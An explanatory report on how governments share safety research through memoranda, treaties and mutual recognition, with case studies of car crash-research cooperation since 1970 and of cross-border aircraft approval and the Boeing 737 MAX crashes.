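# International agreements to share safety research, and their limits for AI

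## What a safety-research agreement is and how to judge one

A safety-research agreement is a written arrangement between governments, or the agencies they make responsible for a hazardous technology, to share what they learn about its dangers. Agencies for cars, aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors have worked under such arrangements for decades. Since 2024 governments have also signed them for artificial intelligence, often through AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI. These agreements usually take the form of a memorandum of understanding (MoU), in which agencies record what they intend to do together, normally without creating a legal duty to do it. Britain and the United States signed an MoU on AI testing in 2024.

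Signing a memorandum of understanding takes very little effort, so counting signatures is almost useless for judging safety. A better test is what the agencies sent each other afterwards and whether anybody acted on it, though this is harder to find out.

### The instruments, from loosest to tightest

The loosest instrument is the joint statement, a text that leaders or ministers issue after a meeting to record what they agreed. It reads much like a press release and typically has no articles or exit clause. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) collects more than 800 American examples. It describes most joint statements as routine, though they include the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué, which opened the way to normal relations between the United States and China.

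An MoU looks more like a treaty, often with numbered paragraphs, an amendment procedure and a termination clause. Bradley and colleagues gathered over 2,400 formal but non-binding agreements from American agencies, some only after freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits. They found that 53% had terms on information exchange and 20% had terms on research and technical cooperation.

A confidentiality commitment is a promise by one agency to protect non-public information that it receives from another. Without one, a regulator often cannot lawfully send a company's unpublished test data abroad. Only 20% of the agreements in the American collection have confidentiality terms, so at least a third promise to share information without them. Unless the agencies signed a separate commitment, they can share little under those agreements that they could not have published.

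In a jointly funded research project, the agencies commit money as well as exchanging research. An official at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Bradley and colleagues how his agency would set up such a project with Canada on aircraft de-icing. The two sides would first agree an umbrella memorandum, then an annex that sets up the research programme, and then an appendix in which each side commits $200,000 and both share the findings. All of this can be non-binding, but the FAA's legal guidance requires a binding agreement if the two sides must exchange money or staff.

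Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts the other's inspections or approvals in place of its own. That is a large step, because each side also takes on the mistakes of the other's inspectors. Many agencies go only as far as reliance, in which they use the other body's assessment as an input but make their own decision.

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Breaching a treaty or leaving it improperly has legal consequences. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but presidents also make binding "executive agreements" without that vote.

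The ordering is rough because legal force and practical commitment don't always go together. Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, reproduces a mutual-recognition clause from a non-binding MoU, in which two countries accept each other's educational qualifications.

### What makes an MoU non-binding

Whether an agreement is a treaty or a memorandum of understanding (MOU) depends on what its signatories intend. The UK government's *Treaties and MOUs* (2022), the foreign ministry's official guide, treats this as the key difference between the two. In the House of Lords' *Working Practices* debate (2022), a peer pointed out that the guide rules out any hybrid.

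American officials apply a test with more parts, set out in the State Department's regulation *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations. The parties must intend the agreement to be legally binding, the undertaking must have some significance, and the language must be specific enough to tell whether a party has performed. A promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is too vague to pass. The same regulation lists continuing scientific cooperation, including exchanging information and pooling data, among the things that may amount to a binding agreement. Safety research is therefore a suitable subject for a treaty, but agencies choose to keep it out of treaties.

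The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, is developing a common definition of non-binding international agreements. The chair of its drafting committee presented a provisional text in June 2026. As Fife (2026) explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, the text covers written agreements, including those made by government agencies, that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The committee chose the words "as such" because a non-binding text may still have legal relevance, for instance as evidence of how states read a treaty.

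Drafters signal through their choice of words whether they intend a text to be binding. Hill, a treaty lawyer who advises the British foreign ministry, notes that a treaty has "parties" and "obligations" and uses "shall", while an MoU has "participants" and "commitments" and uses "will". In Britain, "will" marks a non-binding text. But the State Department warns in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* that neither "will" nor the title "Memorandum of Understanding" settles the question for the United States, which has signed MoUs that it regards as binding. Agencies follow the advice unevenly. Bradley and colleagues found "will" in 69% of the formal non-binding agreements and "shall" in 45%.

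A plain disclaimer of legal force is safer than relying on the choice of verb. The 2022 arrangement under which Britain planned to send asylum seekers to Rwanda included such a disclaimer. The consequences troubled the House of Lords International Agreements Committee, which concluded in *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Rwanda* (2022) that neither the people affected nor the two governments could enforce the arrangement's safeguards. Similarly, if a research partner withholds an unfavourable test result under a non-binding agreement, an agency can complain or stop sharing its own results, but it cannot enforce the agreement.

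MoUs are also hard to find. The British government normally lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, but an MoU can take effect on signature. The Lords committee found no central register of MoUs, and a speaker in the House of Lords' *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster* debate (2026) pointed out that the scrutiny rules still do not cover them. American law requires more disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that since October 2023 the State Department has had to report "qualifying" non-binding instruments to Congress and publish many of them. An instrument qualifies if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if a senior member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. Instruments made under defence or intelligence authorities are exempt. A routine exchange between two technical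 agencies can easily fall outside the rule, so a lack of public records is weak evidence that the agencies did nothing.

### Why agencies prefer it

The first attraction of non-binding agreements is that they are quick to make, and no legislature has to vote on them. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that clearing one with the State Department takes an exchange of emails, perhaps with a request to change "shall" to "intend to". Britain's foreign ministry recommends non-binding agreements for technical or administrative matters whose details change often, and for defence or technology documents that must stay classified.

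Agencies sometimes use non-binding arrangements because of limits on a partner's authority or their own funding. According to an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American reactor regulator, agencies in Canada, Australia and India can sign only non-binding arrangements at their own level, and a binding one has to go to a higher level of government, which can take years. The Environmental Protection Agency often has no dedicated budget for its foreign projects, and one of its officials said it prefers a form of agreement that lets it stop if funding disappears. Leaving is simple in any case, since a typical clause in Hill's collection lets a party withdraw with six months' written notice.

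Whether an information exchange needs legal force is disputed. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, argues that it does not, because the exchange is continuous and each side's wish to keep receiving information is enough incentive to keep sharing it. The official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that her office generally prefers binding agreements for exchanging information, since they put more emphasis on the commitment. Hathaway's reasoning works well where both sides have a steady supply of comparable material. It works less well for a single embarrassing report that an agency has reason to withhold, because the other side could easily miss the omission and so would not retaliate.

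### Four things that agencies can share

The easiest things to share are methods and tools, such as test procedures, measuring equipment, software and the design of a crash-test dummy. They contain few secrets, and an agency benefits when others adopt its method because their results can then be compared with its own.

Research results are the findings those methods produce. Some can be published, but sharing results that include a manufacturer's confidential data or reflect badly on a domestic firm usually requires a confidentiality commitment.

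Unlike research, warnings about incidents lose value over time. A report of a cracked component is most useful to a foreign regulator before the same component cracks in its own country. The agency that sends the report bears most of the embarrassment, while other countries get the benefit.

Access to the product itself means having a car to crash, a drug sample to analyse or an AI model to test before its release. The agency seldom owns the product, so it needs the maker's consent or a legal power to test it. Consent to one government's tests does not automatically cover another's. The same problem arises with information that the original supplier provided under conditions.

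### A scale of results

The parties to an agreement can work together for years without making anything safer. Sorting their results into six levels helps to distinguish what they did from its effect on safety. The same levels apply to a brake test and a test of an AI model.

1. **Officials met.** There was a workshop, a visit or a signing ceremony.
2. **Information passed.** One side received something that it did not already have.
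3. **A joint product appeared.** The agencies produced a common test method, dataset, report or standard.
4. **One side relied on the other's work.** It shortened or dropped a test, study or inspection because the partner had done it.
5. **A safety decision changed.** A regulator refused an approval, ordered a recall or rewrote a rule, and would have acted differently without the partner's contribution.
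6. **Harm fell.** Fewer people died, fell ill or suffered losses as a result.

An agreement need not move through these levels in order. One phone call about a faulty part can go straight from the second level to the fifth, and a working group can spend a decade publishing joint reports that no regulator relies on. Reliance, the fourth level, avoids duplicated effort, but it can also do damage, because an error in one country can pass unchecked into another.

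There is less evidence for the higher levels. Agencies announce their meetings and joint reports, and approval documents tend to record reliance. Establishing the last two levels requires knowing what would have happened without the agreement, which nobody observed.

An invented case shows why it is hard to tell whether an agreement changed a decision. Under an MoU, country A's rail agency sends its counterpart in country B test results showing that a certain brake valve sticks in hard frost. Eight months later, B orders operators to replace the valve. B's own inspectors had logged two sticking valves the previous winter, however, the manufacturer was already offering a free replacement, and B's order cites only "available evidence". A's results may have caused the order, hastened it by a month or had no effect. A might also have sent the results without the MoU, since the two agencies had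 been on good terms for years, which is why they signed it.

Harm is an even worse measure of whether an agreement worked. Suppose that the old valve caused one serious accident every ten years on average, and that replacing it halves the rate. If accidents occur independently, the chance of five years without one is about 78% with the new valve and 61% with the old one. Five years without an accident are therefore weak evidence that the replacement worked, let alone the MoU. Rarer disasters take longer to yield a meaningful count, and many safety agreements are aimed at very rare ones.

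A claim at the fifth level is credible when a decision document cites the partner's evidence, or when a regulator reversed a settled position soon after receiving that evidence. A claim at the sixth level would ideally rest on a comparison with similar countries that did not get the information, but such comparisons rarely exist.

### Whether networks of agencies can handle conflict

Scholars call agencies that deal directly with their foreign counterparts, without going through diplomats, transgovernmental networks. The best-known account of them is by the American lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter, who argued in *The Real New World Order* (1997) that the state was not disappearing but separating into its courts, regulators and legislatures, each of which was building ties with its equivalents abroad. In *Accountability in Global Governance Through Transnational Networks* (2004), she credited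 these networks with making national rules converge, improving compliance and deepening cooperation. Simply sharing information contributes to convergence, because a survey of many countries' practices, with a considered code of the best ones, gains authority without legislation. She also drew on Kal Raustiala, another international lawyer, for the argument that convergence often makes more formal agreements possible later.

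Informal cooperation has grown. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count 27 informal intergovernmental organisations in 1990 and more than 140 since, while formal ones rose only from 320 to 340. This growth is first-level evidence, but the main objection to Slaughter concerns what the networks can do when members disagree.

The law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier made that objection in a 2009 article, which he summarised for an online symposium in Opinio Juris' *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He argued that networks can solve problems in which everyone gains from a common answer, but fail where interests conflict or somebody has an incentive to cheat. A defender of networks, replying in Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), restated the objection more bluntly as the charge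 that members can ignore a network because it cannot make them do anything they dislike. The defender then listed what networks had achieved anyway, including capital rules for banks, accounting standards and mutual recognition in drug regulation.

That list is good evidence that members of these networks do more than talk. It is weaker evidence against Verdier, because drug regulators who recognise each other's inspections both save work. Bank capital is the better counterexample, because a common rule costs some countries' banks more than others'.

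The disagreement matters for the four things that agencies share. Agreeing on common test methods is close to a pure coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. The philosopher Andrei Marmor, quoted by Bradley and colleagues, holds that for such problems it makes no practical difference whether an agreement is binding. Warning that a national manufacturer's product is dangerous is not that kind of problem, nor is giving early access to a product that a government regards as a strategic asset. If Verdier is right, agreements should do well on methods and stall on warnings and access, regardless of their wording. Slaughter and Raustiala would expect partners to make progress over time. American antitrust officials described that pattern to Bradley and colleagues, saying that they use MoUs to build trust and may turn to a binding agreement once they have it.

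## Car crash research shared between governments since 1970

Countries can share car safety research for decades without adopting the same rules. The United States has exchanged crash research with other car-making countries under government agreements since 1970, but manufacturers still have to adapt European cars before selling them in America, and vice versa.

### The Experimental Safety Vehicle programme

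The exchange began within NATO. In April 1969 President Nixon proposed that the military alliance also work on problems that technology causes in civilian life, and NATO set up its Committee on the Challenges of Modern Society to do so. Under that committee, the US Department of Transportation started the Experimental Safety Vehicle (ESV) programme in 1970. Governments would sponsor prototype cars that put safety first and meet periodically to compare progress. The United States signed bilateral agreements with France, West Germany, Italy, Britain, Japan and Sweden. The agreements with Japan and Sweden brought in carmakers from outside NATO.

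Each country was to work on the kind of car it knew best, as US Transportation Secretary Volpe (1971) explained in *Remarks Prepared for Delivery by U.S. Secretary of Transportation John A. Volpe* when Britain and Italy signed their agreements. The American programme covered cars of roughly 4,000 pounds (1,800 kg), the most common size on American roads, while the British and Italians would contribute their skill with small cars. Governments would provide "the push and much financial support", and manufacturers would build working prototypes. Volpe said that engineers and officials from the three countries had already been working together informally for months, and that Britain and Italy had attended the programme's conference in France before signing. The agreements may therefore have added money and standing to an existing exchange.

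General Motors finished testing its prototypes in May 1972 and sent four to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator. According to *The United States Technical Presentation* (1973), they came close to the contract's targets for avoiding accidents and protecting occupants but were seriously overweight. The excess weight was a problem because the programme's sponsor had insisted that safety must never become a luxury for the rich.

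Mercedes-Benz says its experimental cars prepared the way for anti-lock brakes, belt tensioners and airbags, some of which reached production only years later. This is the company's own account, and it is hard to know how much the agreements contributed. Carmakers clearly had other reasons to work on safety. According to World of Volvo, the Swedish carmaker's museum, Volvo built its 1972 experimental car, with airbags, anti-lock brakes and a rear-view camera, on its own initiative, while American firms had government support.

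The programme affected American rulemaking, at least on paper. Volpe counted more than 50 vehicle safety standards in force across the United States, the Common Market and other countries, with work under way on some 200 more. He ordered NHTSA's head, Douglas Toms, to re-examine every standard under development and report on how to fit some of that work to the ESV approach of designing a safe car as a whole. This was the closest the early programme came to changing a safety decision, but it resulted from American policy rather than a partner's research.

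The conference continued after the experimental car projects ended. Governments renamed it "Enhanced Safety of Vehicles" in 1991, keeping the initials ESV, and more than 1,050 people attended in 2009. Researchers still present work on crash tests there. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, by Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, is one example.

Europe, however, had its own process for turning research into law. Knack's *Internationale Aktivitäten der Forschung auf dem Gebiet ,Passive Sicherheit von Kraftfahrzeugen'* describes a committee that European governments founded in 1970 in response to the American programme. The committee drafted technical specifications for European and United Nations rules. European and American engineers could hear the same papers at the same conference, then use them to develop separate sets of rules.

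### Sharing research before writing the rules

In April 1996 American and European carmakers held a conference in Washington on what *Towards the harmonization of automobile regulations*, a European Commission notice on CORDIS, called "mechanisms of convergence". They asked for common safety and environmental rules, an intergovernmental process to produce them, and coordinated research (Federal Register, 1996). A month later, at the ESV conference in Melbourne, governments agreed on the International Harmonized Research Activities (IHRA), according to *International Harmonized Research Activities*, a page on the vehicle regulation site GlobalAutoRegs.

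NHTSA had proposed IHRA on the sensible idea that it should be easier for governments to agree on the science before they write rules. Once a country has written a rule around a particular dummy and barrier, its manufacturers have designed cars to pass that test, and changing it is expensive. *International Harmonization of Research* (Kanianthra, 1998) gave the aims as avoiding duplicated work and developing an agreed scientific basis for future standards. Governments divided the work among groups, with very different results.

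The pedestrian group did best. Mizuno reported to the 2005 ESV conference that the group had two tasks, to analyse recent pedestrian accidents in the member countries and to design common test procedures that reflected them. Its work contributed to the UN's global regulation on pedestrian safety, adopted in 2008, under which testers fire artificial heads and legs at the front of a car.

The biomechanics group worked on a universal side-impact dummy. *International Harmonized Research Activities (IHRA) status report* (Eppinger, 2001) describes specifications based on the body sizes of people at risk around the world, as well as how the dummy should respond to a blow and which readings should count as an injury. A separate industry-led project built WorldSID, a world side-impact dummy that the UN later wrote into its global regulation on side impacts with poles. Australia ran crash tests to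 support that regulation in 2010 and planned more with Canada.

The compatibility group had the harder job of studying what happens when cars of different weights and shapes hit each other. Its *Status report IHRA compatibility and frontal impact working group* described only progress towards a test. In 2002 NHTSA reported a "wide diversity of opinions and preferences" about which method to use. One candidate was a moving barrier whose mass a laboratory could adjust to match the cars on its own country's roads. Regions would have shared this method but had different pass marks. The group produced no common rule, and a later European project was still choosing among candidate tests.

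The group on intelligent transport systems, meaning electronic aids to driving, mostly exchanged information. Its report, also titled *International Harmonized Research Activities*, mentions seven research priorities, a newsletter and an offer to help a UN working group.

The two groups whose research contributed to common rules both measured what a crash does to the human body, which differs less between countries than car fleets do. This fits Verdier's prediction that networks succeed where everyone gains from a common answer. A compatibility test is different because it determines whether makers of heavy or light vehicles have to redesign them.

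### The 1998 agreement

Governments needed a way to turn shared research into common rules, but the existing UN agreement did not suit the United States. Under that agreement, made in 1958, countries accept each other's approvals of cars and parts. The Council of the European Union explains that manufacturers can follow one set of rules, knowing that other members will recognise their products as compliant. This requires a public authority that approves cars before sale. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning body, notes in its *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* that Europe has such authorities, whereas American manufacturers certify their own cars. The American government therefore has no approvals to exchange.

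The 1998 agreement avoided this problem by having countries share the text of a rule but not approvals. The plan was for IHRA to supply the evidence and test method, a UN expert group to draft a global technical regulation, and the agreement's executive committee to vote on it. Each country would then put the text through its own rulemaking, as the law firm Sidley describes for a recent regulation. NHTSA welcomed the agreement because it gave the United States a vote and a chance to influence how strict the world's rules would be, but public-interest groups worried that citizens would have less say.

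The pedestrian regulation shows that governments can work on a safety rule together without all adopting it. The European Union has required pedestrian protection in car fronts since the mid-2000s, while the United States has no such requirement, as Planetizen's *Inferior US Vehicle Standard Threaten European Safety* points out. NHTSA proposed one only in 2024. Still, American delegates asked the committee in March 2021 to postpone a vote on an amendment because their analysis showed that it would weaken protection against head injuries, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR 9*.

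### Are the two sets of rules equally safe?

Under mutual recognition, the United States and the European Union would each admit cars that met the other's rules, so they would not need common ones. Regulators now accept each other's inspections of drug factories and some of each other's aircraft approvals in much the same way. When the two sides were negotiating a trade agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, the American carmakers' association paid for a study of whether mutual recognition would be safe for cars. The University of Michigan ran the study with SAFER, a Swedish vehicle-safety centre, and with French and British institutes. *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015) is the report of that study.

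Comparing injury rates directly would have been misleading, because Americans and Europeans have different kinds of crash. The researchers separated risk, the chance of injury in a given kind of crash, from exposure, the mix of crashes that people have. They fitted one statistical model to cars built to American rules and another to cars built to European rules. Both models used the same predictors, including the change in speed, the direction of the crash, the occupant's age and whether they wore a seat belt. The researchers then applied both models to the same American crashes, and again to the same European ones, so that any difference in predicted risk should come from the cars.

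The American data came from a federal sample of investigated crashes. The European data, weighted to resemble crashes across the European Union, came from detailed studies in Britain, France and Germany and from a project covering eight countries. The analysis covered front-seat occupants aged 13 or over in cars from model year 2003 onwards. It counted deaths and injuries rated 3 or higher on the standard six-point severity scale.

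Even in this study, the European databases' terms of use barred the researchers from sharing the raw records, although NHTSA publishes its crash data. The researchers instead calculated each model's log-likelihood, a measure of how well it fits the data, separately for each dataset. Because the datasets were independent, they could add up these scores without combining the records. They scored 193,563 candidate models for front and side crashes and 164,865 for rollovers, and chose those with the best total. Safety bodies could use the same method wherever they may analyse confidential records but not send them abroad.

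A journal version, Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018), gives the main results:

| Crashes | Serious injury risk, US-rule cars | Serious injury risk, EU-rule cars | EU minus US, percentage points (95% interval) | Chance that the gap is under 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side, US | 3.5% | 2.3% | −1.2 (−5.1 to 2.7) | 59% |
| Front and side, EU | 6.5% | 5.2% | −1.3 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 39% |
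| Rollover, US | 7.1% | 12.8% | +5.7 (−6.4 to 17.9) | 17% |
| Rollover, EU | 6.7% | 10.3% | +3.6 (−5.5 to 12.8) | 25% |

European cars probably protected people better in front and side crashes, and American cars in rollovers. All four intervals include zero, so the study does not firmly establish either advantage. But mutual recognition requires evidence that the two groups of cars are essentially equivalent, and failing to find a clear difference does not provide it. The last column uses a method from generic drug testing to estimate the probability that the difference lies within a tolerable band. Flannagan and colleagues chose the two-point band arbitrarily, as an illustration. The band is generous, since two points is more than half of the 3.5% risk in the first row, yet the difference had only a 59% chance of falling within it.

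The 2015 report also looked at equipment for avoiding crashes. Darkness raised pedestrian deaths less in the United States than in Europe, which may mean that American headlamps light pedestrians better, though the estimate was uncertain. Driver's-side mirrors seemed to work better in European cars, but only Portugal and Britain supplied usable data. The researchers warned that their results could not prove that the rules caused any of these differences. Buyers in one region might choose safer cars than the law requires, and manufacturers also design for consumer crash ratings.

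Safety campaigners have cited the study with more confidence than its results justify. The Planetizen article presents European models as 33% safer in common front and side crashes. That figure roughly matches the first row of the table, but the article omits the row's uncertainty interval and the rollover results. The same calculation for European crashes, which matter more for deciding whether to admit American cars to Europe, gives 20%.

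The study therefore gave negotiators little help in defending mutual recognition. If anything, it supported adopting the better rule for each kind of crash, the slow work that mutual recognition was meant to avoid. The trade talks stalled in 2016, so better evidence might still not have produced a deal.

### Why the rules stayed apart

Trade interests may help keep the rules separate, but they also create pressure for common ones. Separate rules can protect domestic manufacturers, and The Spokesman-Review reports fears that recognition could let more Chinese brands into the American market. But large carmakers asked for common rules in 1996 and paid for the injury study in 2014. The newspaper also reports that adapting a car to both sets of rules can add millions of dollars to its development cost.

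Mutual recognition returned because of trade, not because of any new finding about crashes. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement* (2025), the EU and the United States said as part of a tariff deal that they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. ETSC's *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe's roads* (2025) objected that Europe was putting trade ahead of lives, and pointed to the emergency braking and lane-keeping systems that Europe requires. Huang's *EU fast-tracks US tariff deal, adds three Trump safeguards* (2026) reported that the European Parliament approved the tariff part in June 2026, after President Trump had threatened 25% tariffs on cars. But a Commission spokesperson told WardsAuto in 2026 that the two sides had not yet agreed on recognition. Meanwhile, the EU keeps adding to its safety rules. In November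 2026, parliamentary committees backed new requirements, including a system to detect children in cars, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026).

Different roads and fleets help to explain why the compatibility group failed, but the injury study gives some evidence against them as a general explanation for different rules. If each region had tailored its rules to its own conditions, its cars should do best in its own crashes. Instead, the estimates favoured European cars in front and side crashes on both continents, and American cars in rollovers on both. This evidence against local tailoring is weak because the intervals around the estimates are wide, and America's many pickups and SUVs may have affected the results.

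The United States stayed out of the 1958 agreement because of differences between legal systems, but those differences do not explain why it went without a pedestrian rule. The 1998 agreement was designed to work with American law, and NHTSA had already used it in 2007 to bring its door-lock standard into line with the first global regulation. However, each government must still make its own domestic rule, which gives it a second chance to delay or do nothing.

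A difference in priorities seems the best remaining explanation for the pedestrian case. European policy gave weight to the safety of people outside the car much earlier than American policy did. Shared research can show how hard a bonnet hits a pedestrian's head, but each government still has to decide how much its manufacturers should spend on making the bonnet softer.

Existing rules make all of this harder to change, so automated driving, which has fewer of them, is a useful test. In June 2026 the UN forum adopted a global regulation on automated driving systems with support from the United States, the European Union, China, Japan, Britain and Canada. UN News (2026) reports that these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum also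 adopted a parallel regulation under the 1958 agreement. Countries in that agreement can therefore recognise each other's approvals of automated cars, while the United States still has to write its own rule.

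## Aircraft approvals and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other far more than car regulators do. When a European airline buys a new American jet, European officials examine part of the work behind its American approval and accept the rest, rather than repeat years of testing. This saves much effort, but it only works if the first regulator understands the aircraft. The American regulator did not understand the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the jets crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board.

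### How a second country approves an aircraft

The country whose regulator oversees an aircraft's designer is called the state of design. Its regulator approves the design by issuing a type certificate, and must tell other countries about dangerous faults for as long as the aircraft flies. That regulator is the FAA for Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for Airbus. Other regulators then "validate" the design by reviewing the first regulator's decisions and confirming that the aircraft meets their own rules.

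A binding agreement in force since 2011 governs how the United States and the European Union validate each other's aircraft approvals. The FAA and EASA set out the working details in their *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, which they revise themselves. Each agency must treat the other's certification as if it had certified the aircraft itself under its own laws.

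The current version of the procedures, Revision 7, sorts designs and design changes into "basic" and "non-basic". For a basic change, the second agency does no technical work. It either accepts the change automatically or issues its own certificate within 15 working days. For a non-basic change, it may carry out a technical review. A change is non-basic if it meets any of ten criteria, such as using new technology, using existing technology in a novel way or needing a new exemption from the rules. Another is that it affects a "safety emphasis item", which is a subject on the second agency's public list of those it wants to examine for itself.

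A new airliner always counts as non-basic, but a new model added to an existing type certificate counts as basic unless it meets at least one of the criteria. The 737 MAX was added as a new model to a certificate from 1967, but a redesign of that size would very probably meet at least one criterion.

The first regulator decides how to classify the project. If the second regulator disagrees, it can mark the case for a later audit but must follow the classification in the meantime. Even in a technical review, the second regulator's staff must justify reading a test report and get their managers' approval. Both regulators also record the hours they spend on each other's aircraft, with the stated aim of reducing them.

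These procedures are tighter than the ones that applied to the MAX. Europe approved the aircraft in spring 2017 under Revision 5, from 2015. The agencies signed Revision 6 that September, and AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017) reported that the new revision would let them accept more approvals without technical involvement. The agencies were therefore already moving towards less checking, but Revision 6 came too late to explain the MAX's approval.

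### What Boeing told the regulators

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher up, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

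*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test from November 2012. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing never told the FAA, because no specific rule required it to.

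In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system, because they worried that calling it a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". They also agreed to make a planned presentation to EASA match that description. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf approved the plan.

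On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful and let it activate at lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

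Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, and had called it "new". The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system's existence, but complained that Boeing had played down what the system did.

The FAA also left much of the checking to Boeing. After the crashes, it convened an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel found that the FAA had initially let Boeing's own authorised staff accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and handed over more as work went on. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself, then delegated those too. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced specialists and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Most regulators delegate, and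 the panel did not think the amount of delegation was unsafe in itself.

Foreign regulators had even less information. Novelty is one of the main reasons for a second regulator to look closely at a system, and the panel thought that the FAA's technical staff should have been clearly told that MCAS was new. By describing it as an extension of an old system, Boeing made close scrutiny less likely in both the United States and Europe.

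Canada came closest to finding the problem. After a test flight in November 2016, its regulator, Transport Canada, sent the FAA two "concern papers", which the House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities later obtained. In one, Transport Canada questioned how Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's behaviour in a stall, when the wings lose lift. Under their method, the pilot stopped pulling back once the controls stiffened. Canadian test pilots thought this broke American rules, and neither Boeing nor the FAA had explained the reasoning. The other paper concerned an autopilot that had unexpectedly started a climb during a rapid descent.

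Transport Canada approved the MAX in June 2017 with both questions unanswered. According to the concern papers, it did so to avoid delaying deliveries to Canadian airlines. Officials told the parliamentary committee that such papers are common and don't usually signal a serious hazard.

Transport Canada had good reason to ask about stalls in 2017. David Turnbull, its head of aircraft certification, said it was trying to find out whether MCAS should count as stall protection, which would have required more scrutiny. Two years later, the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not rule out that MCAS and related functions were acting as stall protection. It also found that a single failure might set them off. A proper answer to the Canadians' question might have led them to discover that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

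### Two crashes and the order of the groundings

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on what pilots should do if the tail's trim moved without their command. The directive did not mention MCAS, but Boeing sent airlines a message about the system three days later.

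On 19 November, three weeks after the crash, the FAA and Transport Canada signed a plan to accept more of each other's design approvals with little or no technical review. Turnbull later said that the plan was never meant for large airliners and that he had doubts about its goal.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. In both this crash and that of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor had caused the flight-control software MCAS to keep pushing the nose down.

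China grounded its MAX fleet on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. That day the FAA told other regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy, but Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union stopped MAX flights on 12 March. Canada closed its airspace to the aircraft on 13 March after analysing new satellite data, an official told the House of Commons of Canada. The United States grounded the aircraft later that day.

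The United States, as the state of design, had the best access to information about the aircraft but was among the last to ground it. The countries that grounded it first had no better evidence, but they had seen two similar crashes of a new aircraft and were not prepared to wait for an explanation. The agreements on approvals did not prevent this, since each country kept control of its own airspace.

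Transport Canada noticed only after the second crash that it was missing information. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, one of its officials explains that the information had been absent during validation and that the FAA provided its full analysis when Canada asked for it. The FAA was evidently willing to share the analysis, but Transport Canada had not known that it needed it.

### The Joint Authorities Technical Review

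The FAA set up the review to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the American accident investigation board, chaired a team of 28. They came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation regulators of the European Union, Canada, Brazil, Australia, the United Arab Emirates, China, Japan, Indonesia and Singapore. None of the team members from the FAA had worked on certifying the MAX.

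The team had unusually good access for a group of foreign officials. It met for four weeks in total between about May and September 2019, heard from FAA and Boeing staff, and spent two weeks reviewing certification documents held by Boeing. But it never saw what Boeing had told FAA staff in briefings about MCAS. It also reported that limits on releasing information from the accident investigations had slowed its work. The FAA said the review would not inform its decision on when the MAX could fly again.

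Its most important findings were about how information had reached the FAA:

- Boeing had spread its description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. Staff who read them would not have learned which signals the system used or how far it could move the tail.
- Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some other documents when it extended MCAS to lower speeds.
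- The FAA received Boeing's analysis of possible failures too late to influence the design, and then only in summary. Important assumptions remained in Boeing's internal papers.
- The FAA board that sets pilot training did not know enough about MCAS to realise that it was missing anything.

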